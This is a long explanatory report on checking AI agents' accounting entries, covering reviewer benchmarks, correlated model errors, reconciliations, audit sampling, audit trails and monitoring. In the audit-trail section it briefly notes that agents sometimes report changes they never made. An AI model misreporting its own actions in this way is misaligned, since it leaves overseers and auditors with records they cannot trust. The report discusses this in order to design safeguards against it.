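Here c is the time a missed error takes up later, and r is the time it takes to fix an error found during review. If a missed error takes up 600 minutes, a fix takes ten and finding an error takes five on average (m), the break-even error rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time per invoice is m × ln(error rate ÷ break-even rate). That is about nine minutes for an agent that gets 5% of invoices wrong, and less than one minute for an agent that gets 1% wrong.

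In both cases, 0.85% of the invoices still go out with an error. The company has used the agent's improvement to save time, and its records are no more accurate. The records improve only if the agent's error rate drops below 0.85% or errors become easier to find. This result assumes that reviewers know the true error rate, and it holds only approximately if they stop at the first mistake they find.

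### A second AI model as reviewer

An AI reviewer can give every invoice the same attention at any volume. But it has to do more than notice that something is wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called AuditBench from 371 financial statements of large companies. They used GPT-4 to invent transactions that would produce each statement, and to insert errors such as a missing line, a wrong amount or an item in the wrong category. The models under test then compared the statements with the transactions. GPT-4's results were:

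| Task | One error in the statement | Several errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the statement is wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 89.9% | 75.2% |
| Find the line with the error | 73.7% | 58.7% |
| Cite the right accounting standard | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Pass every stage, including the correction | 4.1% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 also recognised every correct statement as correct. AuditBench tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The pass mark for the last row was also strict, since the corrected statement had to be almost identical to the original. But an accountant still has to search the whole statement if the model can't identify which line is wrong.

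Newer models have had the opposite problem of flagging correct accounts as wrong. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested models on 43 consistent sets of company accounts and 62 sets with one altered number. Of the 14 models with complete results, nine flagged at least 95% of the consistent sets as wrong. Seven of those nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all of them.

Panda reviewed GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that the model's arithmetic was usually right. In one case, the model added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with the $35.0 billion total for current assets. The rest of the total was in lines that the simplified accounts left out. The instructions contributed to this error by listing relationships to check without mentioning that some lines might be missing. The results therefore apply to one set of instructions,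 and a company could probably get better results by improving them.

False alarms matter because a person has to deal with them. If an AI reviewer flagged all 2,000 invoices in the example above, the staff would need 100 hours a day instead of 20. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better in Panda's test, with no false alarms. At first it caught every altered number, partly by spotting odd decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the numbers, Claude caught 79%. A program with fixed rules also raised no false alarms and caught about half the errors.

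Approvals that depend on company policy are harder than arithmetic. Every model tested in EntCollabBench got most of these approvals wrong when a request needed several reviews in a row.

A second model also helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

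Suppose an agent picks the wrong account for 100 invoices, and a second model working on its own would get 40 of the same invoices wrong. If both choose the same wrong account for 60% of those 40, the second model will miss 24 of the errors. It will choose a different account for the other 76, but 16 of those choices will also be wrong. The second model is still a useful check, but a company that assumed the two models' errors were independent would overestimate how many it catches. Choosing an account also differs from answering an exam question, because a company may have hundreds of accounts to choose from.

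The study also used one model to grade others instead of an answer key. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A company that uses a second model to measure its agent's error rate may therefore underestimate it.

Several models together also seem to catch many more errors than one alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all the systems together caught 93. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, and combining systems also combines their false alarms.

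All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from a paper. In a ledger, the equivalent is an invoice that nobody entered. An AI reviewer that reads only the existing entries has nothing to flag, so finding the missing invoice takes a second source, such as a statement from the supplier.

### What makes review work better

Independent re-entry has the strongest experimental support. To check an agent's work this way, a person enters the important values from the original document without seeing the agent's version, and software compares the two. This takes too long to do for every invoice, but a company could reserve it for master data such as new bank details. To check the agent's choice of account, the person would have to choose one from the evidence.

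A version that takes less work is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this made people rely less on wrong AI recommendations. For any large invoice from an engineering firm, an approval screen could show the question "asset or repair?" and reveal the agent's choice after the reviewer answers.

Showing reviewers the evidence next to the entry also helps. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the relevant passage in the court file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. On requirements that took a lot of searching, it cut errors by up to 62%. The students had more time than court staff do, so the benefit in a busy office may differ.

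The trial compared an assistant that cites evidence with no assistant, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the highlighted passages. An earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, which Worledge and colleagues describe, comes closer to answering that. Among 206 law students, AI highlighting cut the time for a task by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. This is a reason to doubt the usual approval screen, which shows a summary and only links to the document.

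The agent's reasons are a poor substitute for evidence. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations could make people rely more on wrong answers, but helped when they made the answer easy to verify. If the agent's explanation is that it charged an invoice to repairs because similar invoices were charged there, the reviewer can check only the earlier entries, which may also be wrong.

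*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes showing reviewers each value with the exact text it came from, its place on the page, the system's confidence and the result of any consistency check. It also proposes counting how often reviewers correct an error, accept an error, change a correct value or refer an unclear case to someone else. Nobody has yet tested this design, but a company would learn more from these counts than from its approval rate.

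A company can estimate how many errors its reviewers accept by planting known errors in the review queue. If it adds 50 wrong invoices over a month and reviewers catch 30, their detection rate is about 60%, although with so small a sample the true rate could be from 46% to 72%. The software has to remove the planted invoices before they reach the ledger. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well people catch mistakes, as in the experiment with 412 students, but none of these studies tested whether planting errors improves review in an accounts department.

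Reviewers have more time for each invoice if a company sends them fewer, but this only helps if the company picks the right ones. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, a study of questionnaire data, compared random checks with checks of records that a rule had marked suspicious. Age was wrong in 11 of 416 marked records and one of 800 random ones. The number of children was wrong in 12 of 223 marked records and nine of 800 random ones. But a rule about age at marriage produced many false alarms, so each rule needs its own test.

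Reviewers should still check some entries that nothing has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of food benefit payments in the US. If AI flagged every error of the types it could detect and staff reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions would reach their target. If AI flagged just 60% of those errors but staff also carried out ordinary reviews, 25 would. Some types of error never produce a flag, and only the ordinary reviews can find them.

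A company may also want to stop reviewing one kind of invoice, such as phone bills. Lijo calculates that the company would have to check 352 invoices of that kind carefully and find no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below the 0.85% break-even rate. The result wouldn't apply to invoices for overhauls, which may be too rare for a company to collect 352.

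## What do reconciliation and audit catch, and how late?

Once a wrong entry has passed the automated checks and the reviewers, the company looks for it in the ledger mainly through reconciliations, which compare two records of the same thing. A reconciliation is only useful if the records are independent, because a copied mistake appears in both.

The table lists the usual checks, roughly from fastest to slowest. The timings are typical, but companies vary.

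| Check | When | What it compares with the ledger | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation | Daily to monthly | The bank's list of payments and receipts | A correct amount charged to the wrong account |
| Clearing of goods received against invoices | Monthly | Warehouse receipts and suppliers' invoices | A mistake that leaves both amounts equal |
| Detailed ledgers against the general ledger | Month-end | Totals from the same software | A mistake that is in both |
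| Variance review | Month-end | Budgets, last year's figures, managers' explanations | Small errors, and errors already in the budget |
| Stock count | Weekly for some goods, yearly for others | The goods on the shelf | A wrong price |
| Internal audit | Every year or every few years for each area | Contracts, source documents, interviews, software settings | Errors outside the chosen areas and samples |
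| External audit | Yearly, mostly after year-end | Replies from banks and customers, contracts, inspections | Many small errors, and errors outside the samples |

### Comparisons within the month

Many banks send a file of transactions every morning, so a bank reconciliation can reveal an error within a day. If an agent marks a supplier as paid but the bank has rejected the transfer, the ledger shows a payment that the bank statement doesn't. But a reconciliation that matches only dates and amounts will miss a €5,000 payment to the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, because both records show €5,000 leaving on the same day. When reconciliation fails, as it did at Birmingham City Council, the organisation loses its fastest outside check on the ledger.

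The holding account for goods without an invoice should return to zero for each order. The glove order priced at €36 a pair leaves €15,840 there after the supplier bills the true amount. An accountant who sorts the account by age can see this balance at the end of the month. But suppliers sometimes bill an order in parts, so the balance may look harmless and the accountant may wait another month before asking about it. Some software, including SAP's, can automatically move price differences out of the holding account, which leaves the evidence in a different account.

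Accountants also compare detailed ledgers, such as the list of what the company owes each supplier, with the matching total in the general ledger. Both usually come from the same postings, so this comparison mainly catches failed transfers between systems and entries posted directly to the total. It misses an invoice recorded under the wrong supplier, because the total stays the same. In the law firm task from the Mercor and Ramp benchmark, the two records agreed at zero because both lacked the same $23,500. A supplier's statement is better evidence because it can reveal an invoice that the agent missed or entered under another company's name.

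An agent that reconciles invoices it posted may explain away a difference with the same misreading that caused it. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies periodically redo automated reconciliations by hand. COSO is a group of five American accounting and auditing associations, and its general framework for internal control is widely used.

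### Variance reviews and stock counts

In a variance review, accountants compare each cost with the budget or an earlier period and ask managers to explain large differences. This can reveal missing entries, which few other checks do.

COSO describes an illustrative case in which an AI system recorded expected costs based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record that month's cost. The accountants noticed the gap in their month-end variance review, but the omission still prolonged the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The company then added an alert for changes in billing patterns and had the controller, its head of accounting, review the system's logic at every close.

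A stock count checks the records against the strongest evidence, the goods themselves. It would catch the agent's entry of 400 pump seals instead of 40. But if the gloves are recorded at €36 a pair instead of €3, a count of the remaining 180 pairs confirms the quantity and leaves their value at €6,480 instead of €540. A count also doesn't show when or why a record went wrong. If the accountant only corrects the quantity, the agent may misread the next delivery note in the same way.

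### When the machine overhaul would surface

Suppose an agent charges the €60,000 overhaul to repairs on 10 January and the company pays ten days later. The factory normally spends €25,000 a month on repairs.

| Date | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Bank reconciliation | Passes, because €60,000 left the bank |
| 31 January | Clearing of receipts, and detailed ledgers | Passes, because all the amounts agree |
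| Early February | Variance review | Repairs are €85,000 instead of €25,000 |
| December | Stock count | Passes, because the machine is not stock |
| February of the next year | External audit | An auditor may notice the invoice in the repairs account |

The variance review, about four weeks after the posting, is the first real chance to find the mistake. The factory manager will probably explain that the machine had an overhaul, which is true and sounds like a full answer. To find the mistake, the accountant also has to ask how much longer the machine will now run. If the review covers 30 factories that together spend €900,000 a month, the overhaul adds less than 7% to the total, and the accountant may not ask about it at all.

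Internal auditors might find the mistake during the year if their plan includes machinery. Otherwise, the next check is the external audit, 13 months after the posting. External auditors have a good chance of finding it because they often check the repairs account for large items that should be assets. If they miss it, the next clue may come years later, when someone notices that a machine with no remaining book value is still running.

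An annual overhaul is harder to find, because a budget based on last year's spending already includes it.

### How auditors find misstatements

Since the 1980s, researchers have asked auditors what first made them suspect each misstatement. In 1982 Hylas and Ashton studied 281 errors from 152 audits. Auditors first noticed almost half of these errors by questioning the client's staff, comparing figures with what they expected, or rechecking areas where there had been errors in earlier years. Wright and Ashton found a similar share in 1989.

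A later study, *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003), found a much smaller one. It covered up to five of the largest misstatements in each of 58 Norwegian audits for 1997.

| What first signalled the misstatement | Wright and Ashton | Austen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the client's staff | 13.3% | 14.2% |
| Comparison with expected figures | 15.5% | 7.8% |
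| Errors in earlier years | 21.5% | 6.9% |
| **All analysis and enquiry** | **50.3%** | **28.9%** |
| Reading reconciliations, account details and transaction descriptions | 28.7% | 40.8% |
| Checking documents | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Checking arithmetic | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| **All detailed tests** | **47.5%** | **61.9%** |
| Confirmations from outsiders | Not reported | 5.0% |
| Observing stock counts | Not reported | 3.2% |

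The Norwegian auditors often said they tested details because this was more effective or efficient than relying on the client's computer controls. But these tests found about the same share of misstatements in computerised and non-computerised processes, so computers alone don't explain the change. Country and audit firm may matter too. Austen and colleagues know of only one other broad study in which such tests found as many misstatements.

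These percentages partly reflect how auditors spend their time. If they spend more time on detailed testing, they will find more errors that way, whether or not it is the better method. The studies also can't show how many misstatements each method missed.

Eilifsen and Messier reviewed the earlier research in 2000 and found, according to Austen and colleagues, that most detected misstatements were in a small number of accounts and that problems with staff were a major cause. In the Norwegian audits, auditors attributed 47% of the misstatements to a missing control and only 0.8% to errors during computer input, which is where most of an agent's errors arise. Either other checks had already removed the input errors, or they were too small to be among the five largest misstatements, or the auditors didn't notice them.

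Reading through account details and descriptions found the most misstatements in Norway, and it is also the method most likely to find the overhaul. An auditor who sees "machine overhaul, €60,000" in a list of repairs has a reason to open the engineer's report, but loses that clue if the agent has shortened the description to "service".

### Materiality

External auditors look for material misstatements, those large enough to affect the decisions of people who read the financial statements, and don't try to find every error. They set the threshold in advance. In the Norwegian audits it averaged $373,000, at companies with average revenue of about $96 million.

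Auditors may also find an error and let it stand. The Norwegian companies corrected 65% of the misstatements in the study. The corrected misstatements averaged $280,500, and the 35% that stayed in the accounts averaged $136,900.

The overhaul makes the first year's profit €48,000 too low. If the threshold is €300,000, the auditor may add the error to a list of uncorrected differences and accept the accounts. But the auditor must also consider the total of these differences. If the same agent makes the same choice at seven factories, profit is €336,000 too low, which is above the threshold. The auditor will know this only after finding most of the seven errors or asking how the agent treats overhauls.

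A threshold for the whole company is also too high for many decisions inside it. A €48,000 error may not matter to a shareholder, but it could double a factory manager's apparent overspending.

### Samples and repeated errors

Auditors usually test a sample of transactions. According to the National Academies, they use statistical sampling to check whether staff followed the required procedures for individual transactions and whether a balance made up of many items is materially wrong.

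If a share p of transactions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one error is:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Error rate | 25 items | 60 items | 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | Almost 100% |

An auditor who samples 60 entries will probably see an error if 5% of all entries are wrong, but has only a 45% chance of seeing one if 1% are. The auditor also has to recognise the error. If auditors recognise only half the wrong entries they look at, the 45% chance drops to 26%.

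When auditors test a balance, they often give larger items a greater chance of selection. One common method selects an item for every set amount of recorded spending. If that amount is €50,000, a €60,000 overhaul recorded in the repairs account is certain to be in a sample of that account. But the overhaul can't be in a sample drawn from the list of machines and other assets, because the agent never put it there. To find missing assets, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the repairs account or the engineers' records.

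Random sampling can easily miss a mistake that an agent repeats for only one supplier. Suppose a company receives 100,000 invoices a year, and one supplier sends 200 of them, each with a €45 discount that the agent always overlooks. The mistake affects only 0.2% of invoices, so a random sample of 60 has an 11% chance of including at least one of them. Even if the auditor finds one, they may treat it as an isolated error.

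The error is much easier to see in an analysis of all the invoices. Software that groups them by supplier and compares the discounts with last year's will show that this supplier's discounts have dropped from 200 to none. But if the agent has overlooked the discount since the supplier's first invoice, last year's figures contain the same error, and the auditor has to check the discounts against the contract instead.

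### Testing an automated control once

Auditors test controls as well as entries. They check a number of cases when a person carries out the control, such as a manager's approval, because people are inconsistent. A control carried out by a fixed program often needs much less testing.

The main US rule is *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing a company's internal controls together with its accounts. It comes from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The standard allows "benchmarking", in which an auditor who has tested a fully automated control relies on the result in later years without repeating the test. The auditor may do this only if the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work, and must verify that the automated control has not changed.

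Suppose the three-way match has a 5% tolerance. An auditor can test the match with one invoice 4% too high and another 6% too high. If the program accepts the first and stops the second, it should treat every similar invoice the same way until someone changes the program or its settings.

The standard requires auditors to establish a new baseline from time to time but sets no fixed interval. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, says three years is generally considered appropriate, or sooner if the company makes significant changes to the settings. It adds that high-risk areas such as revenue are usually unsuitable for benchmarking.

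This reasoning mostly fails for a language model. An agent that picks the right account 95% of the time will pass a single test 95% of the time, so passing once is weak evidence that it is reliable. The model can also change. The PCAOB considers purchased software especially suitable for benchmarking when program changes are unlikely, for instance because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the code. Customers usually can't modify a model that runs on its developer's servers either, but the developer can replace it.

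The PCAOB warns that an automated control may also depend on related tables, such as the interest rates used by a program that calculates income. An agent that learns from past invoices depends on a record that grows every day, so its answers can change even if the model stays the same.

COSO similarly advises companies to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence, and to reassess the risk before a change in the model, its instructions or its data affects operations. In one of its illustrative cases, a supplier's update made a contract-reading tool less accurate. The company's quarterly monitoring detected this, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. But with only quarterly monitoring, the tool could have made extra mistakes for up to three months.

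Auditors therefore have to test an agent more like a person, with samples from the whole year and new tests after each update. A small sample is less useful when it has to cover several versions of a model. If a company uses four versions for three months each, a sample of 60 entries spread evenly over the year includes 15 from each. If one version gets 5% of entries wrong, those 15 have only a 54% chance of including an error.

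The fixed checks around an agent can still qualify for benchmarking. If a conventional program compares the order, receipt and invoice, an auditor can test that program once, even when an agent typed in the invoice. A confidence threshold is only partly fixed. The auditor can test once that the software stops every entry the agent scores below 95%, but has to test repeatedly whether those scores are accurate.

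### What the rules required in late 2026

The benchmarking paragraphs of *AS 2201* were in force in early December 2026, and the amendments due on 15 December concern other parts of the standard. The standard also does not allow auditors to infer from finding no misstatements that a control works, so a clean sample of invoices doesn't prove that a company's checks on its agent are effective.

COSO offers more specific advice in its AI publication. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) explains that this publication helps companies apply the existing framework and has a different status from the framework itself. The guidance distinguishes between relying on an AI system for a control and merely using it. If an agent matches entries to documents and a manager approves them using only the agent's output, the company relies on the agent. The company is merely using the agent if someone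 repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample. A company that relies on the agent should keep the same standard of evidence as for any other control over its accounts, including records of the model version, its instructions and how staff resolved exceptions.

The professional body AICPA also issued guidance for American auditors in October 2026. It advises them to find out early in an audit how far a company relies on AI for its accounts, and to consider how AI differs from standard automation (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). AICPA has yet to publish its more detailed advice on assessing the risk of material misstatement and judging evidence when a company uses AI, which are the hardest questions for an auditor checking an agent's entries.

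According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, PCAOB amendments set out auditors' duty to evaluate the reliability of information that the company provides from outside sources, such as a supplier's invoice. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies the 2026 accounts are the first affected. If an agent has extracted an invoice's text and saved only the result, the auditor needs the original PDF to check whether the agent read it correctly.

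### What an audit trail has to contain

An audit trail lets someone reconstruct how an entry came about. For a clerk's entry, a user name, a time and the source document are often enough, because an auditor can ask the clerk to explain. An agent's explanation may be wrong, and running the agent again may produce a different answer, so the software has to save the details when the agent acts.

For the overhaul, a useful trail would include:

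| Item | What the company should save |
|---|---|
| Input | The supplier's PDF, the order and any earlier invoices the agent looked up |
| Model | The exact version, its settings, its instructions and the tools it could use |
| Rule applied | The company's rule on repairs and assets, or a note that the agent relied only on past entries |
| Output | The repairs account and the agent's confidence score |
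| Approver | Who approved the entry, when, and what evidence was on the screen |
| Resulting changes | The old and new value of every field, including changes made by automatic workflows |

Most of this is in COSO's guidance, which also calls for recording why someone overrides the system. It warns against collecting so much detail that the process becomes inefficient, and suggests keeping more where an error would matter more.

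The list of changes has to come from the database, because agents sometimes report changes they never made. It should also cover more than the agent's own commands, since a single update in the ServiceNow test led to 88 logged changes. The agent should not be able to edit the list, or a faulty command could erase the evidence along with the record.

Recording the rule is difficult if the company has never written one. In the opinion article *The AP audit problem starts before the AI*, Barbera (2026) argues that most AI systems for paying suppliers fail audits more because of this than because of how the software is designed. In the overhaul example, if the company has no written rule on when work on a machine counts as an asset, an auditor can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or the company never had one.

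A complete audit trail doesn't show that an entry is wrong, because an agent can fully document a bad decision. The trail is most useful after someone finds the first error. If an accountant discovers one missed discount, they can search the trail for the same supplier, model version and instructions to find the other 199 invoices to check.

### Monitoring every transaction

Continuous monitoring tests every transaction, often daily, instead of a sample once a year. It can reveal the missed discounts within weeks, before there are 200 of them. Companies can use fixed rules, statistical methods or an AI model, but all three can produce false alarms.

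False alarms can outnumber real errors even when a test is fairly accurate. If 0.5% of 100,000 invoices are wrong, a test that flags 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones will flag 400 wrong invoices and 1,990 correct ones.

| | Wrong invoices | Correct invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 99,500 |
| Flagged | 400 | 1,990 |

Of the 2,390 alerts, 17% are real. If the agent improves until 0.05% of invoices are wrong, that share drops to 2%, which gives staff good reason to stop taking the alerts seriously. At the original error rate, cutting false alarms to 0.2% of correct invoices would raise the share of real alerts to two thirds.

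These rates are invented, and there is little direct evidence on false alarms from monitoring AI agents. Law and Willett's *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors* studied older methods, using simulated company data to measure how often auditors' analytical methods raised false alarms and how often they missed errors. The methods did worse when the data varied more at random, but a more detailed model of how the transactions arose seemed to partly offset this. For example, a company that knows a supplier bills quarterly can set a narrower expected range for each month than one that knows only the annual total.

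Some methods rarely detect small problems. Digit analysis checks how often each digit appears in a set of amounts against a known natural pattern, in which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis* tested it with suspicious figures invented by graduate students. The method failed to detect the invented figures unless they accounted for more than about 10% of the data. The study was about fraud, and an agent's errors may look different, but a mistake in 0.2% of invoices is far below that level.

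Faulty settings can also produce many false alerts. In another of COSO's illustrative cases, a wrong currency setting made an AI system flag many valid matches between group companies as exceptions, which delayed the month-end close by two days. COSO therefore recommends testing the monitoring system regularly too. A company can do this by planting errors and by checking some transactions that the system did not flag.

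Monitoring every transaction also doesn't make the evidence more independent, because it compares transactions with earlier ledger entries that may contain the same mistake. A daily check of every repair above €10,000 against the engineers' work records could flag the mistake the next morning instead of 13 months later, if the engineers record whether the work extends the machine's life.

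## Why do managers and frontline staff describe AI's errors differently?

A manager may report that an agent handles 97% of supplier invoices without help, while the clerk who sorts out the rest complains that it keeps getting things wrong. Both can be right because they are describing different invoices. Both views have evidence behind them, though the managers have better measurements.

### Measured gains for accountants

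The strongest evidence for the managers' view comes from *Human + AI in Accounting*, a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, registered in 2024 and published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2026. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies. The companies used bookkeeping software in which AI suggests how to classify each transaction and gives a confidence score. This software is closer to an advisory agent than to one that posts entries on its own.

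| Measure | Accountants using AI, compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Clients supported in a week | 55% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower, or about 3.5 hours a week |
| Monthly close | 7.5 days sooner |
| Number of different accounts used in the ledger | 12% higher |

The most impressive result is the faster monthly close. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog post that quotes the working paper at length, reports that accountants took an average of about three weeks after the end of a month to close its books without AI, and about two with it. A factory manager who gets the repair figures a week earlier can also question a strange one sooner.

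The other results need more careful interpretation, because the accountants using AI did not have significantly more clients overall (CFO Brew, 2025). They apparently worked on each client's books more often, so an accountant with 20 clients might deal with 15 of them in a week instead of 10.

The 12% figure measures detail. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. This makes accounts more useful if the entries are right, but a wrong entry can also be detailed. If an agent charges a machine overhaul to "pump repairs" instead of "repairs", the ledger becomes more detailed, but the overhaul is still missing from the company's assets.

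The accounting firms in the field data had also chosen to use AI, as Choi and Xie acknowledge in their registration. A well-run firm may be more likely to buy new software and would probably close its books faster anyway. Choi and Xie therefore planned an experiment that randomly assigned accountants to work with or without AI. In a pilot, those with AI sorted transactions faster and more accurately. That is better evidence on quality than the 12%, although the pilot was small.

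The blog post reports that accountants with one standard deviation (a measure of spread) more experience used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which require more judgment. They also stepped in more often when the confidence score was low. Less experienced colleagues sometimes accepted a suggestion despite a low score, which reduced the gains from using AI. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that others used the AI's suggestions too little, which also reduced the gains.

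The 277 people surveyed were practising accountants, although these results are often cited in support of managers. Nearly half said AI helped them meet deadlines and improve accuracy, and 62% were worried about errors. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that only about 10% used AI in their daily routine, so many of the opinions came from people with little experience of it. Almost all the respondents were customers of the software's supplier or worked for an accounting firm that took part in the study.

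There is little sign that AI has damaged the published accounts of large companies. UNC Kenan-Flagler, the University of North Carolina's business school, describes research that found no meaningful link between investment in AI for accounting and the likelihood of a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. But companies restate only for serious errors, so clerks could be correcting hundreds of smaller ones every month without affecting the restatement rate.

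### Work that never enters an error count

Accountants in Choi and Xie's study spent some of the time they saved on quality assurance. The researchers count this as higher-value work, and some of it surely is, but some may be checking what the AI has done. A company can't tell the two apart unless it records why someone opened an entry.

Many corrections leave no trace that anyone would recognise as an error:

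| What a clerk does | What appears in the company's figures |
|---|---|
| Changes the account on an agent's draft and approves it | One approved invoice |
| Phones a supplier to find the right order number | Nothing |
| Reverses a posting and enters it again | Two more postings |
| Keeps a list of suppliers whose invoices the agent always misreads | Nothing |

The list in the last row is an unofficial workaround, and companies had thousands of these before they had agents. In ERP News' *Leverage AI in Your ERP Transformation*, Ken Fischer, chief executive of the ERP services firm Atigro, describes a senior payables clerk who runs a weekly routine to settle a supplier discrepancy that the ERP system doesn't handle. Other staff approve purchases in a group chat because the official route is too slow. Upper management doesn't see these arrangements, and nobody audits them.

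Fischer argues that an agent built from the documented process will run alongside staff workarounds instead of replacing them. Suppose a supplier always bills freight separately, and a clerk keeps a spreadsheet to match each freight bill with its goods. An agent that sees only the ERP system may enter the freight as a new purchase. The clerk then has to correct that entry and still keep the spreadsheet. This is plausible, but Fischer sells an alternative to agents, and he gives no source for his claim that 70% of transactions need someone to step in.

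Direct observation of staff would be better evidence than a vendor's description, but there is little of it for payables, payroll or warehouse work with AI agents. The closest is the University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively*, for which researchers watched staff at the accountancy firm Beever Struthers, read their chat logs and interviewed them. They found early on that AI is highly effective at repetitive tasks, but that its summaries may lose crucial context and its assumptions can blur who is responsible for a judgment. An error rate would capture neither problem. For example, every figure in a summary may be correct even if the summary omits a client's remark that a machine is about to be sold.

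The best-known attempt to measure rework is a 2025 survey by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, published in *Harvard Business Review*. It popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct or complete it. Of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with. The survey covered office work in general, such as reports and emails, whereas a clerk can often correct an invoice in minutes. BetterUp also sells coaching to employers, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the survey identified extra work that the sender doesn't see.

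### Surveys of executives and staff

Few surveys include the same question for both groups. *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers one by Asana, which sells work management software. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) is the original release for another, and FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* gives the figures for both groups. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey of executives alone, which IBM commissioned.

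| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Executives | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asana, published October 2026 | 1,000 Australian leaders and office workers | How well their organisation puts AI into practice, out of 100 | 75.2 | 58.2 |
| Workiva, May 2026 | 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives | At least somewhat confident that AI output in an annual report is accurate without human review | 84% | 76% |
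| Workiva, May 2026 | The executives in the same survey | Internal audits had found AI errors that reached external audiences or the board | 26% | Not reported |
| IBM, September 2026 | 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf | An AI-related incident had reached the board or senior leadership in the past year | About 80% | Not asked |

Asana's 17-point gap is much wider than Workiva's eight-point gap, perhaps because the two companies asked different questions. Asana asked about the whole organisation's progress, which executives direct and are likely to judge kindly, while Workiva asked about the accuracy of a particular kind of output. The groups' agreement on accuracy is more striking than the gap between them. Three quarters of the practitioners were at least somewhat confident in figures that no person had checked.

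The gap Asana found was also wider in large organisations, at about 23 points in those with at least 1,000 employees and about 12 in smaller ones. This could be because large organisations have more layers of management between executives and clerks. They also have more systems, which could make AI harder to use and give staff more to complain about.

News coverage has made Workiva's 26% seem more precise than it is. The wording includes errors that reached the company's own board, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of companies sent false figures to investors. An executive whose company found one wrong number counts the same as one whose company found hundreds. An executive whose company never audited its AI would have nothing to report, so the true share could be higher. Associations Now's *Reports* (2026) attributes the 26% to all respondents and gives a sample of more than 2,700, but Workiva's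 release attributes it to executives and gives a lower total.

*Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports on a similar survey of financial services staff, in which more than six in ten said they believe flawed AI content has reached a client. This figure can't be compared with Workiva's, because Workiva asked what internal audits had found, while a person may believe an error reached a client without having seen one.

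The same executives often express both confidence and doubt. In Workiva's survey, 84% were confident in unreviewed AI output, but only 11% thought their data was good enough for AI. Workiva's chief accounting officer, Junko Swain, suggested that executives may feel confident about AI in the abstract and less so about their own organisation (Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (2026)). The article lists other surveys with the same pattern, including one by the software company OneStream in which 79% of executives believed their data governance could support large-scale AI, yet 61% doubted their own data at least once a month. A company's official optimism may therefore hide doubts among executives as well as frontline staff.

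Each of these sponsors sells something that would help close the gap it found. That affects which questions they ask, though it doesn't make the answers false. None of the surveys had a manager and a clerk judge the same entries.

### Totals and failures

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 invoices a month, processes 9,700 unaided and sends 300 to a clerk. The manager sees a 97% success rate, while the clerk sees only the 300 invoices that went wrong.

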